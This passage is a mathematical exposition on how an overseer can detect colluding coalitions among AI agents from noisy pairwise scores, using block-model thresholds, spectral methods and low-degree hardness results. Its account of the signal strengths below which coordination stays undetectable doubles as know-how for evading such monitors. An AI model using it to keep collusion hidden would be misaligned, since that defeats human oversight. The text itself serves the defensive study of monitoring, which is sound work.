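An overseer can often score the same pair more than once, for example on T separate tasks. Averaging T independent scores divides the noise by √T, so the shift relative to the noise grows to δ√T and the critical number of partners falls to about 4/(Tδ²). When scores are weak, detection depends mostly on the total number of scores per agent, which must be about 4/δ² however the overseer distributes them.

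Looking at a new partner is still somewhat better than looking again at the same one. With a shift of 0.2, an overseer needs about 101 looks per agent if each look is at a different partner, about 123 if it takes 25 looks at each partner, and about 182 if it takes 100 looks at each.

Independent scores of different kinds combine similarly, and if they are weak, their squared shifts add up. *Achieving the Kesten-Stigum bound in the non-uniform hypergraph stochastic block model* (2026) proves a comparable result for scores that cover more than two agents at once. With two groups, a fast method succeeds once the combined signal from sets of all sizes exceeds the Kesten–Stigum threshold.

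### Scoring every pair

If the overseer scores every pair, each agent has n − 1 comparisons, or about n. Setting n equal to 4/(Tδ²) gives the required shift:

δ ≈ 2/√(nT).

This step goes beyond the sparse theorem, which assumes α stays fixed as the population grows. A separate theorem covers the case where every pair has a score and the shift shrinks as 1/√n. Abbe and Boix prove that weak recovery is impossible when the shift is below 2/√n by any fixed factor, and they credit earlier work with showing that the threshold is exactly 2/√n.

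For 100 agents with each pair scored once, the required shift is 0.2, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.556. If each pair is scored ten times, the required shift falls to 0.063, an AUROC of 0.518. Such a detector looks worthless when judged pair by pair, since even at a shift of 0.2 the best cutoff gets 46% of pairs wrong.

One noisy score per pair can be enough because every agent appears in 99 pairs. Suppose the overseer already knew the groups of everyone except one agent. It could measure each of that agent's scores relative to the midpoint, then add the scores with members of the first group and subtract the scores with members of the second. Each score would shift the total toward the correct group by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Over 99 scores, the average shift adds up to 9.9, while the standard deviation grows only to about 9.95 because independent errors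 partly cancel. The total would therefore indicate the correct group about 84% of the time.

In practice the overseer has to work out all the groups at once from the same 4,950 scores. At the threshold, accuracy in a large population is no better than guessing, but above it accuracy rises quickly. Let r = nTδ²/4, which is 1 at the threshold. By a formula that Stephan and Massoulié extend to a wide class of random matrices, the squared correlation between the leading eigenvector of the centered score matrix and the true division is 1 − 1/r. If the rest of the eigenvector behaves like normal noise, the share of agents on the correct side is Φ(√(r − 1)). With 100 agents, a shift of 0.3 would place about 87% of them correctly. A shift of 0.4 would place about 96% correctly, even though the pair detector's AUROC would be only 0.61. Both percentages are large-population estimates, and results for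 a single group of 100 agents would vary around them.

These low requirements depend on the two groups being equal in size. Of the 4,950 pairs, 2,450 are within groups and 2,500 are across them, so every score gives some information about how the agents are divided. If five of the 100 agents colluded, only 10 pairs would have shifted scores, and a different limit applies to such small coalitions. The errors must also be independent, because noise shared by many pairs does not cancel when the overseer adds up the scores.

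### When the overseer does not know the score distributions

The optimal weight w(s) depends on p_in and p_out, which an overseer rarely knows. This hardly matters for yes-or-no tests, because the two answers have weights of 1 − 2e and −(1 − 2e), and multiplying all weights by the same number does not change which groups a spectral method finds. The 2015 algorithms of Saade and colleagues therefore reach the threshold without the error rate as an input. The same holds approximately for weak normal scores, because their optimal weight is nearly proportional to their distance from the midpoint. With two equal groups, the average of all scores is a good estimate of that midpoint.

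Poorly chosen weights can be expensive, however. Stephan and Massoulié calculate when their spectral method succeeds with any bounded weight v(s) in place of the optimal one. If the overseer chooses pairs at random, the condition is in essence

α > 2(E_in[v²] + E_out[v²]) / (E_in[v] − E_out[v])²,

where E_in and E_out are averages over pairs within and across groups. Suppose that weak scores have a baseline three standard deviations above zero, perhaps because all the agents share a style, and the overseer does not subtract it. The baseline cancels in the denominator but makes the numerator about ten times as large, so the guarantee requires about ten times as many comparisons. Recording test results as 1 and 0 instead of 1 and −1 doubles the requirement, exactly as discarding the negative results does.

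If the distributions are unknown, the overseer may want to learn them from the same scores. Below the threshold this fails, as it does for a and b. Lelarge and colleagues prove that no estimates of the two distributions converge to the true ones in this case. A histogram of all the scores shows only a blend of p_in and p_out, and many pairs of distributions produce the same blend.

An algorithm can also fail to learn the parameters when the data would allow it. In the simulations, for example, a low initial guess for λ never changed. Ghandali shows that this happens because belief propagation settles on equal probabilities for every group. Each link then appears equally likely to lie inside a group, so the updated values of a and b keep their old ratio.

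Dall'Amico, Couillet and Tremblay (2021), in *Nishimori meets Bethe*, propose a way around this for two groups when one parameter β is unknown. They assume that, within a group, a score of x is e^(2βx) times as likely as a score of −x, and that the reverse holds across groups. Normal scores with means of δ/2 and −δ/2 fit this description, with β = δ/2. The method adjusts β until the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the scores is close to zero. They argue from theory and simulations, without a complete proof, that it succeeds whenever the best possible method does. They also warn that a wrong β can make recovery fail when it would otherwise succeed.

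Another option is to estimate the score distributions from a small labeled sample. Saade and colleagues did this with 200 labeled points when they tested belief propagation on artificial datasets of 20,000 points. The estimated distributions were noisy and overlapped heavily, but the method still grouped the points very accurately from a few random comparisons per point. An overseer could obtain labeled pairs by instructing some agents to collude in test runs, provided their scores resemble those of agents colluding on their own.

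## Why standard spectral clustering fails on sparse data

Spectral methods are a common way to find groups from pair scores. They compute the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of scores and use each agent's entries in those eigenvectors to assign it to a group. If the overseer scores every pair, this works down to the threshold. If each agent has only a few links, the standard matrices can fail even when the groups are strong enough to recover, because chance irregularities in the network produce large eigenvalues unrelated to the groups. Two less common matrices mostly avoid this problem.

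### How groups stand out when every pair has a score

Suppose that n agents form two equal groups, with labels +1 and −1. Once the overseer subtracts the midpoint between the two mean scores, the score of agents i and j equals (δ/2)·x_i·x_j plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, where x_i and x_j are their labels. The score matrix is therefore the sum of a group part and a noise part W. The group part has a single nonzero eigenvalue,

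θ = nδ/2,

and its eigenvector is the list of labels. The eigenvalues of the noise fill a range from about −2√n to 2√n, known as the bulk.

The eigenvalues of the sum are not simply those of the two parts. Let u be the list of labels scaled to length 1. An eigenvector v of the whole matrix, with eigenvalue z, satisfies

θ(u·v)u + Wv = zv.

Solving for v and taking the product with u gives 1/θ = u·(z − W)⁻¹u. Since the noise is unrelated to the labels, the right-hand side is, in a large population, the average of 1/(z − w) over all noise eigenvalues w. Call this average G. For random noise it satisfies nG² − zG + 1 = 0, and substituting G = 1/θ gives

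z = θ + n/θ.

Outside the bulk, G is always smaller than its edge value, 1/√n. An eigenvalue can therefore leave the bulk only if θ exceeds √n, which means δ exceeds 2/√n, the threshold when every pair is scored.

With 100 agents, the bulk ends at about 20. A shift of 0.4 produces an eigenvalue of 25, which is easy to see, and a shift of 0.3 produces one of 21.7. A shift of 0.1 produces none outside the bulk. *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations of large random matrices* (2009) proves that many kinds of random matrix have such a transition, with a matching transition in the eigenvectors. According to *Outlier eigenvalues and eigenvectors of generalized Wigner matrices with finite-rank perturbations* (2026), mathematicians have extended the theory to matrices whose noise level varies from entry to entry, as it would if some pairs of agents were harder to score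 than others.

The same calculation applies to links. The adjacency matrix has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. Its group part has the eigenvalue (a − b)/2, which equals dλ, and its entries have a variance of about d/n instead of 1, so d takes the place of n in the formulas. The bulk ends at 2√d, and the groups add an eigenvalue at

dλ + 1/λ

if dλ exceeds √d. That is the Kesten–Stigum condition dλ² > 1. The largest eigenvalue mostly reflects how many links each agent has, so the overseer reads the groups off the second eigenvector. Nadakuditi and Newman (2012), in *Graph spectra and the detectability of community structure in networks*, derived this transition, and their result is accurate when agents have many links. With few links per agent, the noise no longer stays inside the bulk.

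### Agents with many links

In a sparse network, some agents have several times the average number of links by chance. For example, an agent might have nine neighbors that have no other links. If this central agent has the value 3 and each neighbor has the value 1, multiplying by the adjacency matrix replaces each agent's value with the sum of its neighbors' values, so the central agent gets 9 and each neighbor gets 3. Every value triples, so 3 is an eigenvalue. In general, an agent with k such neighbors produces an eigenvalue of √k.

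Neighbors usually have links of their own, which raises the eigenvalue. If every other agent in the surrounding tree has d further links, solving the same equations gives

k/√(k − d)

for any agent with more than 2d links. This value always lies beyond the edge of the bulk at 2√d. An agent with more than twice the average number of links can therefore add an eigenvalue that has nothing to do with groups.

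In *Spectral redemption* (2013), Krzakala, Moore and colleagues simulated 20 networks of 4,000 agents with a = 5 and b = 1. These values give d = 3, λ = 2/3 and dλ² = 1.33, so the groups are recoverable. The formula gives a group eigenvalue of 3.5, just outside the bulk edge of 3.46. But the second eigenvector had no correlation with the groups.

The number of well-connected agents explains why. Such a network has about 48 agents with eight or more links, and an agent with eight links produces an eigenvalue of about 3.6. The best-connected agent typically has about 11 links, which gives an eigenvalue of 3.9. The corresponding eigenvector places about 74% of its squared weight on that agent and its direct neighbors, so an overseer who used it to divide the fleet would be picking out that agent's surroundings. These figures come from the tree formula and are approximate because real surroundings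 vary.

The problem worsens as the population grows. The group eigenvalue stays at 3.5, while the largest number of links any agent has rises slowly, to about 14 among a million agents. Hiesmayr and McKenzie (2023), in *The Spectral Edge of Constant Degree Erdős-Rényi Graphs*, prove that in random networks without groups, the largest eigenvalues depend on small neighborhoods around the agents with the most links. Each corresponding eigenvector is localized, meaning that its weight decays exponentially with distance from such an agent.

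Deleting the well-connected agents to fix this problem also discards the information in their links. With d = 3, deleting every agent with more than six links removes only 3% of the population, but it reduces the number of onward links at each step through the network from 3 to about 2.45. In a population with dλ² = 1.2, this would lower dλ² to 0.98, just below the threshold, and the signal would be lost.

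### Dangling chains and the Fiedler vector

Many clustering programs instead use the Laplacian matrix L, which has each agent's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for each linked pair. For any vector v with one value per agent, v·Lv is the sum of (v_i − v_j)² over all links. This sum is zero when all agents have the same value, but equal values don't separate the agents, so the overseer uses the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue, called the Fiedler vector. It minimizes the sum among vectors of fixed length whose values average zero. A monitor for AI agents described in a later section also uses this vector.

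Spectral clustering looks for a division that cuts few links, but in a sparse network the division that cuts the fewest is usually trivial. Separating an isolated agent from everyone else cuts no links. With d = 3, about 200 of 4,000 agents are isolated, so the overseer has to remove them first, along with any small detached clusters. The remaining network still includes chains and small trees attached to the rest by a single link.

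Zhang and Rohe (2018), in *Understanding Regularized Spectral Clustering via Graph Conductance*, call these dangling sets. They compare divisions by conductance, which is the number of links leaving a set divided by the number of link ends in it. A chain of four agents with three internal links and one external link has seven link ends, so its conductance is 1/7. In the network with a = 5 and b = 1, one in six of a true group's link ends leads outside the group, so its conductance is 1/6. The chain's conductance is lower, so by this measure cutting off the chain is a better division than separating the two groups.

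A network of 4,000 agents with d = 3 contains about five dangling sets of four agents and two larger ones. Zhang and Rohe prove that the expected number of dangling sets of any given size grows in proportion to the population. Each pair of dangling sets adds at least one small eigenvalue to the normalized Laplacian, a common variant that rescales each entry by how many links the two agents have. A large population has so many of these eigenvalues that the one that comes from the groups is hard to pick out.

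They also tested the method on 37 real networks, using half of the links to divide each network and the other half to check the result. The smaller part often had at most a few hundred members. In some networks, none of the held-back links fell inside that part, so the method had found a pattern that existed only in the links used to make the division. An overseer can run the same check by setting aside some of the flags.

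Regularization partly fixes this by adding a weak link between every pair of agents. Zhang and Rohe set the total weight added to each agent equal to the average number of links per agent. In the example, this gives the four-agent chain 12 more units of external weight and raises its conductance from 1/7 to 13/19. The true group's conductance rises only from 1/6 to 1/3, so the group becomes the better division. On the real networks, regularization produced parts with thousands of members that also performed better on the unused links. However, Stephan and Zhu (2024), in *Community detection with the Bethe-Hessian*, note that methods based on regularized adjacency or Laplacian matrices have yet to reach the Kesten–Stigum threshold.

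### A gap without localization

Localized eigenvectors may not be the whole problem. Kawamoto and Kabashima (2015), in *Limitations in the spectral method for graph partitioning*, used the replica method, a technique from physics without a full mathematical justification, to estimate when Laplacians would find two groups if localization did not interfere. For the normalized Laplacian, their estimate is

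a − b = 2d/√(d − 1),

compared with 2√d at the theoretical limit. In terms of signal strength, the Laplacian needs dλ² to exceed d/(d − 1), which is 1.5 when agents have three links on average.

Kawamoto and Kabashima obtain the same formula for networks in which every agent has exactly d links, but it does not indicate a weakness of the method in that case. An agent reached along a link has only d − 1 further links, so the general condition that Krzakala and colleagues give for uneven numbers of links also becomes (d − 1)λ² > 1. The gap exists only when the number of links varies at random, where the estimate depends on a further approximation.

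In their simulations of random networks, localization was a serious problem at an average of six links per agent, which is well above the threshold, but a much smaller problem at eight. The table shows that both difficulties shrink as agents have more links. The middle column gives the expected number of agents that exceed 2d links by chance, and the last column applies Kawamoto and Kabashima's formula.

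| Average links per agent (d) | Agents per 1,000 with more than 2d links | dλ² the Laplacian needs without localization |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 9 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 1.05 |

An overseer with 20 or more flags per agent could therefore often use a standard matrix safely, if the number of flags varies between agents only by chance. But a coordinator agent that exchanges messages with everyone would be highly connected however many flags the overseer collected.

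### Walks that never turn back

An agent with many links produces a large eigenvalue because a walk can step from it to any of its neighbors and straight back. Krzakala and colleagues proposed forbidding the step back. Their non-backtracking matrix B has a row and a column for each direction of each link. The entry for the steps u→v and v→x is 1 if x differs from u, and all other entries are 0.

This removes both kinds of disturbance. A walk can no longer bounce between a well-connected agent and its neighbors, and a walk that enters a dangling tree reaches a dead end, so such trees contribute only eigenvalues of zero. In a large population with two equal groups above the threshold, the remaining picture is simple:

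- The largest eigenvalue is close to d.
- The groups add a second eigenvalue close to dλ.
- All other eigenvalues lie within a distance of about √d from zero in the complex plane.

The second eigenvalue is dλ, the factor by which the signal grows with each step along a chain of links. Above the threshold, suitably scaled sums of the labels at increasing distances converge to an eigenvector.

Counting walks gives the radius of the bulk. For any matrix, the sum of |μ|^(2r) over all eigenvalues μ is at most the sum of the squared entries of its r-th power. In a sparse network, each row of B^r contains about d^r ones, so the average of |μ|^(2r) is at most about d^r. Almost all eigenvalues therefore lie within √d of zero.

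The group eigenvalue lies outside the bulk when dλ exceeds √d, which is again the condition dλ² > 1. In the example with a = 5 and b = 1, d is 3, dλ is 2 and √d is about 1.73, so the condition holds. To assign agents to groups, the overseer sums the second eigenvector's entries over the links that lead into each agent and takes the sign of the total.

The counting argument allows a few stray eigenvalues outside the bulk. *Non-backtracking spectrum of random graphs* (Bordenave, Lelarge and Massoulié, 2015) proves that these stray eigenvalues are absent in the limit of a large population if all groups have the same average number of links per agent and that number exceeds 1. It also proves that a random network without groups has only one eigenvalue outside the bulk. Counting the eigenvalues outside the bulk is therefore a test for whether groups exist.

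Krzakala and colleagues compared the methods on networks of 100,000 agents with two groups and three links per agent. The non-backtracking matrix came close to the accuracy of belief propagation down to the threshold. Unlike belief propagation, it doesn't require estimates of a and b. Methods based on the adjacency matrix, the Laplacian and two related matrices did no better than guessing until the signal was well above the threshold.

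The difference was just as clear with three groups. In a network of 30,000 agents with d = 3 and a = 10b (so dλ² = 1.69), clustering with the non-backtracking matrix placed about 81% of agents correctly. Clustering with the adjacency matrix placed about 34% correctly, compared with 33% for guessing.

### The Bethe Hessian

The non-backtracking matrix has two rows for every link, so a network of 4,000 agents with three links each needs a matrix with 12,000 rows. It is also not symmetric, which makes its eigenvectors slower and less reliable to compute. Saade, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2014), in *Spectral Clustering of Graphs with the Bethe Hessian*, proposed a symmetric matrix with one row per agent:

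H(r) = (r² − 1)I − rA + D.

Here I is the identity matrix, A is the adjacency matrix, D has each agent's number of links on its diagonal, and r is a number the overseer chooses.

Apart from 1 and −1, a number μ is an eigenvalue of B exactly when H(μ) has an eigenvalue of zero. For large r, all eigenvalues of H(r) are positive. As r decreases, one of them crosses zero each time r passes a real eigenvalue of B. In the paper's example, with a = 7, b = 1 and d = 4, the first crossing occurs at r = 4 and the second, which corresponds to the groups, at r = 3. The bulk reaches zero at r = 2, the square root of d. There, only the two informative eigenvalues are negative, and the overseer can infer the groups from the second one's eigenvector. For colluders that avoid each other, the overseer uses H(−√d) instead.

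The diagonal of H(r) keeps this method from failing the way the standard matrices do. An agent with many links has a large positive diagonal entry, so it produces large positive eigenvalues, while the informative ones are negative. More generally, if a list of values v is nonzero only on a tree-shaped part of the network, then v·H(r)v is positive for every r above 1. A well-connected agent and its surroundings usually form a tree, and so does a dangling chain, so neither can produce a negative eigenvalue by itself.

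In simulations by Saade and colleagues, the Bethe Hessian was slightly more accurate than the non-backtracking matrix, but guarantees for it were not proved until 2026. Stephan and Zhu proved that the number of clearly negative eigenvalues is correct when d is at least 2, and that the eigenvectors recover the groups when d is large enough. In *The Bethe-Hessian down to the Percolation Threshold*, Dong and McKenzie (2026) extended the eigenvalue result to every d above 1.

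In October 2026 the same two mathematicians proved in *Bethe Hessian Recovery through the Kesten-Stigum Regime* that the eigenvectors also achieve weak recovery for every fixed d above 1, down to the Kesten–Stigum threshold. No method could work at a smaller d, because the network then breaks into small pieces. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced a version of the main argument after they gave it their earlier paper and asked whether the ideas could be extended to the eigenvectors. For two equal groups, however, the theorem guarantees a margin over guessing of at most 1/512, or 0.2 percentage points, though simulations do far better.

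Dong and McKenzie's experiments suggest that when r = √d, the edge of the bulk sometimes contributes an extra negative eigenvalue. An overseer should therefore count only eigenvalues clearly below zero, or risk reporting a group that does not exist. If some agents have many more links than others for reasons unrelated to the groups, a different value of r works better. Dall'Amico, Couillet and Tremblay (2019), in *Revisiting the Bethe-Hessian*, identify a value that makes the division into two groups insensitive to such differences. For graded scores, Saade and Lelarge define a version of the matrix that uses the weights w(s) in place of plain links.

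### A localized eigenvector of the non-backtracking matrix

The non-backtracking matrix can also have localized eigenvectors. In *Localized eigenvectors of the non-backtracking matrix*, Kawamoto (2015) constructed an example from two cliques, sets of agents that all link to one another. Each member of the first clique also links to one outside agent, and its counterpart in the second clique links to the same one. The resulting matrix has an eigenvector with positive values on one clique, negative values on the other and zeros everywhere else.

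For a pair of six-agent cliques, the eigenvalue is about 3.62. Kawamoto attached such a pair to networks of 1,000 agents with two groups and d = 3. The group eigenvalue dλ cannot exceed 3 in these networks, so it is always smaller than the cliques' eigenvalue. The second eigenvector was uncorrelated with the groups even when the groups were fairly strong.

Such localization seems to be rare for the non-backtracking matrix. In 11 real networks, its leading eigenvectors were never strongly localized, while those of the Laplacians often were. The overseer can check for localization with the inverse participation ratio, which is the sum of the fourth powers of an eigenvector's entries divided by the square of the sum of their squares. The reciprocal of this ratio is roughly the number of agents on which the eigenvector is concentrated. This number is 12 for the two cliques, but it would be comparable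 to n for an eigenvector that divides the whole population.

A localized eigenvector of this kind may itself be a useful finding for someone monitoring AI agents. Six agents that all link to one another almost never occur by chance in such a sparse network, so they are worth investigating even though they give no information about how the other agents are divided.

### When a spectral method finds nothing

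A null result from the adjacency matrix or a Laplacian means little if agents have only a few links each. The overseer can check how many agents have large entries in the eigenvector. If only a dozen do, the method has found a well-connected agent or a dangling chain and has not tested for large groups. The data may still contain enough information to detect a coalition. *Graph energy as a measure of community detectability in networks* (Böttcher, Porter and Fortunato, 2026) shows that a quantity based on all the eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix changes distinctly at the detectability threshold, even though the leading eigenvectors fail above it. Rerunning the analysis with the Bethe Hessian takes little extra effort.

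If the non-backtracking matrix or the Bethe Hessian also finds only the one eigenvalue that every network has, then any division into two equal groups has dλ² of about 1 or less, provided the population is large and fits the model. No other method could then recover the groups from the same links. This conclusion does not follow if there are five or more groups, or a single small coalition.

Even for two equal groups, the null result only limits how strong the coordination can be. With three flags per agent, up to 79% of the flags could fall inside the groups without producing a visible eigenvalue, so the overseer would need more flags to rule out weaker coordination.

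## Many coalitions and the gap between possible and computable detection

When a fleet splits into two equal groups, a fast method can find them whenever any method can. With five or more groups, however, there are signal strengths below the Kesten–Stigum threshold at which an overseer with unlimited computing time could recover the groups by trying every possible grouping, but nobody knows a fast method that would.

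### Thresholds for three or more groups

Above the threshold, fast recovery is possible for any fixed number q of equal groups. Chin and colleagues credit the proof to Abbe and Sandon and extend it to numbers of groups that grow with the population. Mossel, Sly and Sohn proved that below the threshold, no method achieves weak recovery for three or four groups, provided that agents have enough links on average. For five or more groups, they proved that the threshold is not the information-theoretic limit.

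Banks and colleagues give explicit bounds on where that limit lies. Every method fails if the average degree d is below

2 ln(q − 1) / ((q − 1)λ²),

and exhaustive search succeeds if d exceeds

2q ln q / [(1 + (q − 1)λ) ln(1 + (q − 1)λ) + (q − 1)(1 − λ) ln(1 − λ)].

The table lists values for both bounds and for the Kesten–Stigum threshold, 1/λ². The three columns on the right give average links per agent. In the top row, members of the same group never link to each other.

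| Groups | λ | Every method fails below | Exhaustive search works above | Fast methods work above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.25 | 11.1 | 14.4 | 16 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 124 | 318 | 400 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 31 | 93 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 37 | 159 | 400 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 9.3 | 55 | 100 |

When members favor each other (λ > 0), the formula for exhaustive search falls below the Kesten–Stigum threshold only with 11 or more groups. For five to ten such groups, a gap exists, but these bounds do not give its width.

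The bounds also imply that a fast method never needs more than (q − 1)/(2 ln(q − 1)) times as many flags as the best conceivable method. That factor is 1.44 for five coalitions, 3.2 for 20 and 10.8 for 100. With five coalitions, an overseer who can collect 44% more flags of the same quality therefore does not need exhaustive search.

### Why trying every grouping can work

Exhaustive search succeeds when no wrong grouping fits the data as well as the true one. Consider a grouping unrelated to the truth. Each of the network's dn/2 or so links falls inside one of its groups with probability 1/q. In the true grouping, the share of links inside groups is p = (1 + (q − 1)λ)/q. The probability that the unrelated grouping reaches this share by luck is about e^(−dnK/2), where

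K = p ln(pq) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)q/(q − 1)).

There are about q^n groupings, so the expected number of chance matches is about q^n · e^(−dnK/2). It tends to zero once dK/2 exceeds ln q, which rearranges to the formula for exhaustive search. Above that point, any grouping with the expected numbers of links within and between groups must resemble the true one, so the overseer can go through all groupings and keep the first that fits.

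With few groups, looking for the single best grouping can miss hidden coalitions. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Evidence thresholds of collapsed structured block models*, study a common variant that scores each grouping after averaging over the unknown link probabilities. They prove that the best-scoring grouping retains the hidden structure only above a bound from the same kind of counting argument. For up to ten groups, this bound lies above the Kesten–Stigum threshold, where the evidence summed over all groupings begins to favor hidden structure. Between the threshold and the bound, an overseer who looks only at the best-scoring grouping would conclude that there are no coalitions, although the data as a whole favor their existence.

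### Why an uninformed search gets stuck

Below the threshold, belief propagation reveals nothing about the groups if the group probabilities start out nearly equal, because each round shrinks the small differences between them. But a search that starts from the true groups can stay there, because an agent whose neighbors are correctly labeled tends to get the correct label too.

Ghandali simulated both starts on networks of 50,000 agents in five groups, with links much rarer inside groups than between them. The table shows the share of agents placed in the correct group. Guessing would place 20% correctly.

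| dλ² | Random start | Start from the true groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 21.4% | 21.8% |
| 0.88 | 21.7% | 81.5% |
| 0.95 | 23.8% | 90.6% |
| 1.00 | 92.7% | 92.7% |

At 0.88 and 0.95 an accurate solution exists and is stable, but a search that begins at random has nothing to guide it there.

An overseer might not be able to recognize a stable solution, because other groupings might fit equally well. For these two signal strengths, the formula of Banks and colleagues guarantees that exhaustive search works from about 18.6 and 18.3 links per agent. The simulated networks had about 16.0 and 17.1, below the guaranteed range. Physicists expect the true grouping to become recognizable at a point called condensation, above which groupings close to the truth carry most of the probability.

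Some search methods get stuck even where fast recovery is possible. Gibbs sampling repeatedly redraws one agent's group at random, with probabilities that depend on the other agents' current groups. At dλ² = 1.5, belief propagation recovered the groups in about 50 rounds, but Gibbs sampling was still no better than guessing after 30,000 passes over the network. It stayed stuck until dλ² reached 2 or 3. If an overseer runs this kind of search and it fails, the signal could still be well above the threshold.

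### Low-degree polynomials as a stand-in for fast methods

Simulations can show only that particular methods fail. To cover many methods at once, researchers study polynomials in the links. Let Y_ij be 1 if agents i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. A polynomial of degree D is a weighted sum of products of at most D of these variables. For example, the product Y_12·Y_23·Y_13 equals 1 exactly when agents 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, so the number of triangles is a polynomial of degree 3. Counts of longer paths and cycles are also polynomials, and polynomials of degree about log n can approximate many spectral methods.

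Chin and colleagues measure how well such a polynomial can tell whether agents 1 and 2 share a group. Let x be 1 − 1/q if they do and −1/q if they do not. The low-degree correlation is

Corr_D = max E[f(Y)·x] / √(E[f(Y)²] · E[x²]),

where the maximum runs over all polynomials f of degree at most D. A value of 0 means that every such polynomial is useless, and 1 means that some polynomial gives the answer exactly. Ghandali shows that the best polynomial reduces the mean squared error of a guess about the pair by the fraction Corr_D².

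The main hardness theorem of Chin and colleagues applies when q is at most n^(1/2 − ε) for some fixed ε > 0 and dλ² is below 1 by a fixed margin. Then

Corr_D ≤ C√(q/n)

for every degree D up to a small power of n, where C does not depend on n. For five groups in a fleet of a million, √(q/n) is about 0.002, so these polynomials reduce the squared error by about C² times five millionths. Above the threshold, by contrast, a degree proportional to log n is enough for a correlation that does not vanish.

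The theorem requires *a* to be at least a fixed fraction of *b*, which excludes groups whose members never link to each other. Chin and colleagues think this restriction comes from their method of proof. Their model assigns agents to groups independently, so group sizes vary slightly. *Low-degree lower bounds via almost orthonormal bases* (Carpentier, Giancola and colleagues, 2025) proves less precise bounds of the same kind for groups of exactly equal size.

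### More groups than the square root of the population

Chin and colleagues also found that fast recovery below the Kesten–Stigum threshold is possible when q is far above √n, so that each group has far fewer than √n members. An overseer can then judge directly whether two agents belong to the same group by counting the walks between them.

Ghandali gives a short calculation. Two agents in different groups have about d^k/n walks of length k between them, with random variation of about √(d^k/n). Sharing a group adds about q(dλ)^k/n walks. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

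(dλ²)^(k/2) · q/√n.

Below the threshold, (dλ²)^(k/2) shrinks as walks get longer. If there are few groups, q/√n is also tiny, and no single pair can be judged. With far more than √n groups, q/√n is large enough to compensate for a while. The walks still have to be long enough to span a group, which requires (dλ)^k to reach about n/q. If q = n^χ, both requirements can be met when

dλ^(1/χ) > 1.

For 1,000 agents in 100 groups of ten, χ is 2/3. If each agent has 100 links, the condition would lower the required λ from 0.1 to about 0.046. Chin and colleagues prove a weaker result, which requires dλ^(1/χ) to exceed C(log d)² for some constant C. Even if C were 1, with χ = 2/3 their guarantee would improve on the Kesten–Stigum threshold only if each agent had more than a hundred billion links. In Ghandali's simulations, the critical λ did fall with d at about the predicted rate for χ up to 0.7.

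Chin and colleagues asked whether their new condition marks the true limit of fast recovery. Carpentier, Giraud and Verzelen (2025), in *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities*, provide evidence that it does, apart from logarithmic factors. They prove that polynomials of degree about log n fail below it at any density of links, and that fast methods succeed above it in many denser networks too. The best pattern to count depends on the density, and long paths are close to optimal only in sparse networks. If agents from different groups link with probability about 1/√n, or about 100 links per agent in a network of 10,000, counting triangles or common neighbors is enough.

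The gap between possible and computable detection remains even with this many groups. Chin and colleagues prove that, when q grows with the population, exhaustive search recovers the groups if dλ exceeds 14, and no method does if dλ is below 1. Neither condition depends on χ.

### When detection is easy and recovery is not

Below the Kesten–Stigum threshold, low-degree polynomials cannot even determine whether groups exist if the number of groups, q, is fixed. Chin and colleagues prove that if q grows, counting triangles is enough to determine this for any fixed d and nonzero λ. Groups multiply the expected number of triangles by 1 + (q − 1)λ³, which grows without limit as q increases.

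For example, suppose a million agents form 100 groups, with d = 10 and λ = 0.2, so dλ² is only 0.4. Without groups, there would be about 167 triangles, with a standard deviation of 13. The groups raise the number to about 299, which is ten standard deviations higher, so the overseer can be almost certain that coalitions exist. But these triangles involve fewer than 900 agents. About half of them each lie entirely inside a single group, so they are excellent leads on which of those agents belong together, but they don't help the overseer group the other 999,000.

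*Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* explains why recovery is so much harder than detection. An overseer who could recover the groups could also build an extremely reliable test for whether they exist. The test would divide the data into two parts with independent noise, find groups in one part, and check whether the other part agrees. If there are no groups, agreement occurs only by luck, with a probability that shrinks exponentially as the population grows. A detection method can succeed with far more frequent false alarms. The paper uses this argument to derive the hardness of recovery when q is well below n^(1/8), assuming that low-degree polynomials are a good guide to all fast methods on a related testing problem.

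### How strong the evidence for hardness is

Hopkins conjectured in 2018 that if low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish a structured network from a purely random one, then no fast method can. He required that the structured model treat all agents alike and that the method tolerate some random changes to the links. The most general version of the conjecture is false.

*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) refuted the version of the low-degree conjecture that covers algorithms slower than polynomial time. Its counterexample hides the values of a polynomial over a finite field in a network and shuffles the agents. Polynomials in the links cannot detect this structure, even at degrees close to n, but an error-correction technique called list decoding detects it in about n^(log n) steps. The result left open whether the conjecture held for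 polynomial-time methods.

*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) gives a counterexample. Each agent in the network has a hidden string of bits, and a randomly chosen algebraic rule determines each link from the strings of its two agents. Any small set of links looks exactly like fair coin tosses, but the links across the whole network obey algebraic relations. To detect these relations, Mao's test picks about log n of the n agents as anchors and records their links to about √n other agents. It multiplies these entries together in small batches and checks whether the resulting table has a lower rank than a random one would. The test takes time at most proportional to n² and still works after someone replaces a small fixed fraction of the links with random ones.

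Neither construction provides a method for the block model, where links are independent once the groups are fixed, so there are no exact algebraic relations to exploit. The counterexamples also work because small patterns, such as triangles, carry no information about the hidden structure, but in the block model these patterns carry information about the groups. Mao suggests that a corrected conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that remains detectable after noise, but finding a natural condition that does so is an open problem.

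The case for hardness therefore depends on how well low-degree calculations have predicted the block model itself, and so far they have done well. They give the correct threshold for two groups, where the answer is known. Counting walks, which works below the Kesten–Stigum threshold when there are more than √n groups, is closely related to low-degree polynomials. For a fixed number of groups, Ghandali reported in October 2026 that no polynomial-time method was known to work below the threshold. This makes it reasonable for an overseer to plan as if the barrier were real, but it would be risky to assume that the barrier will keep a coalition hidden indefinitely.

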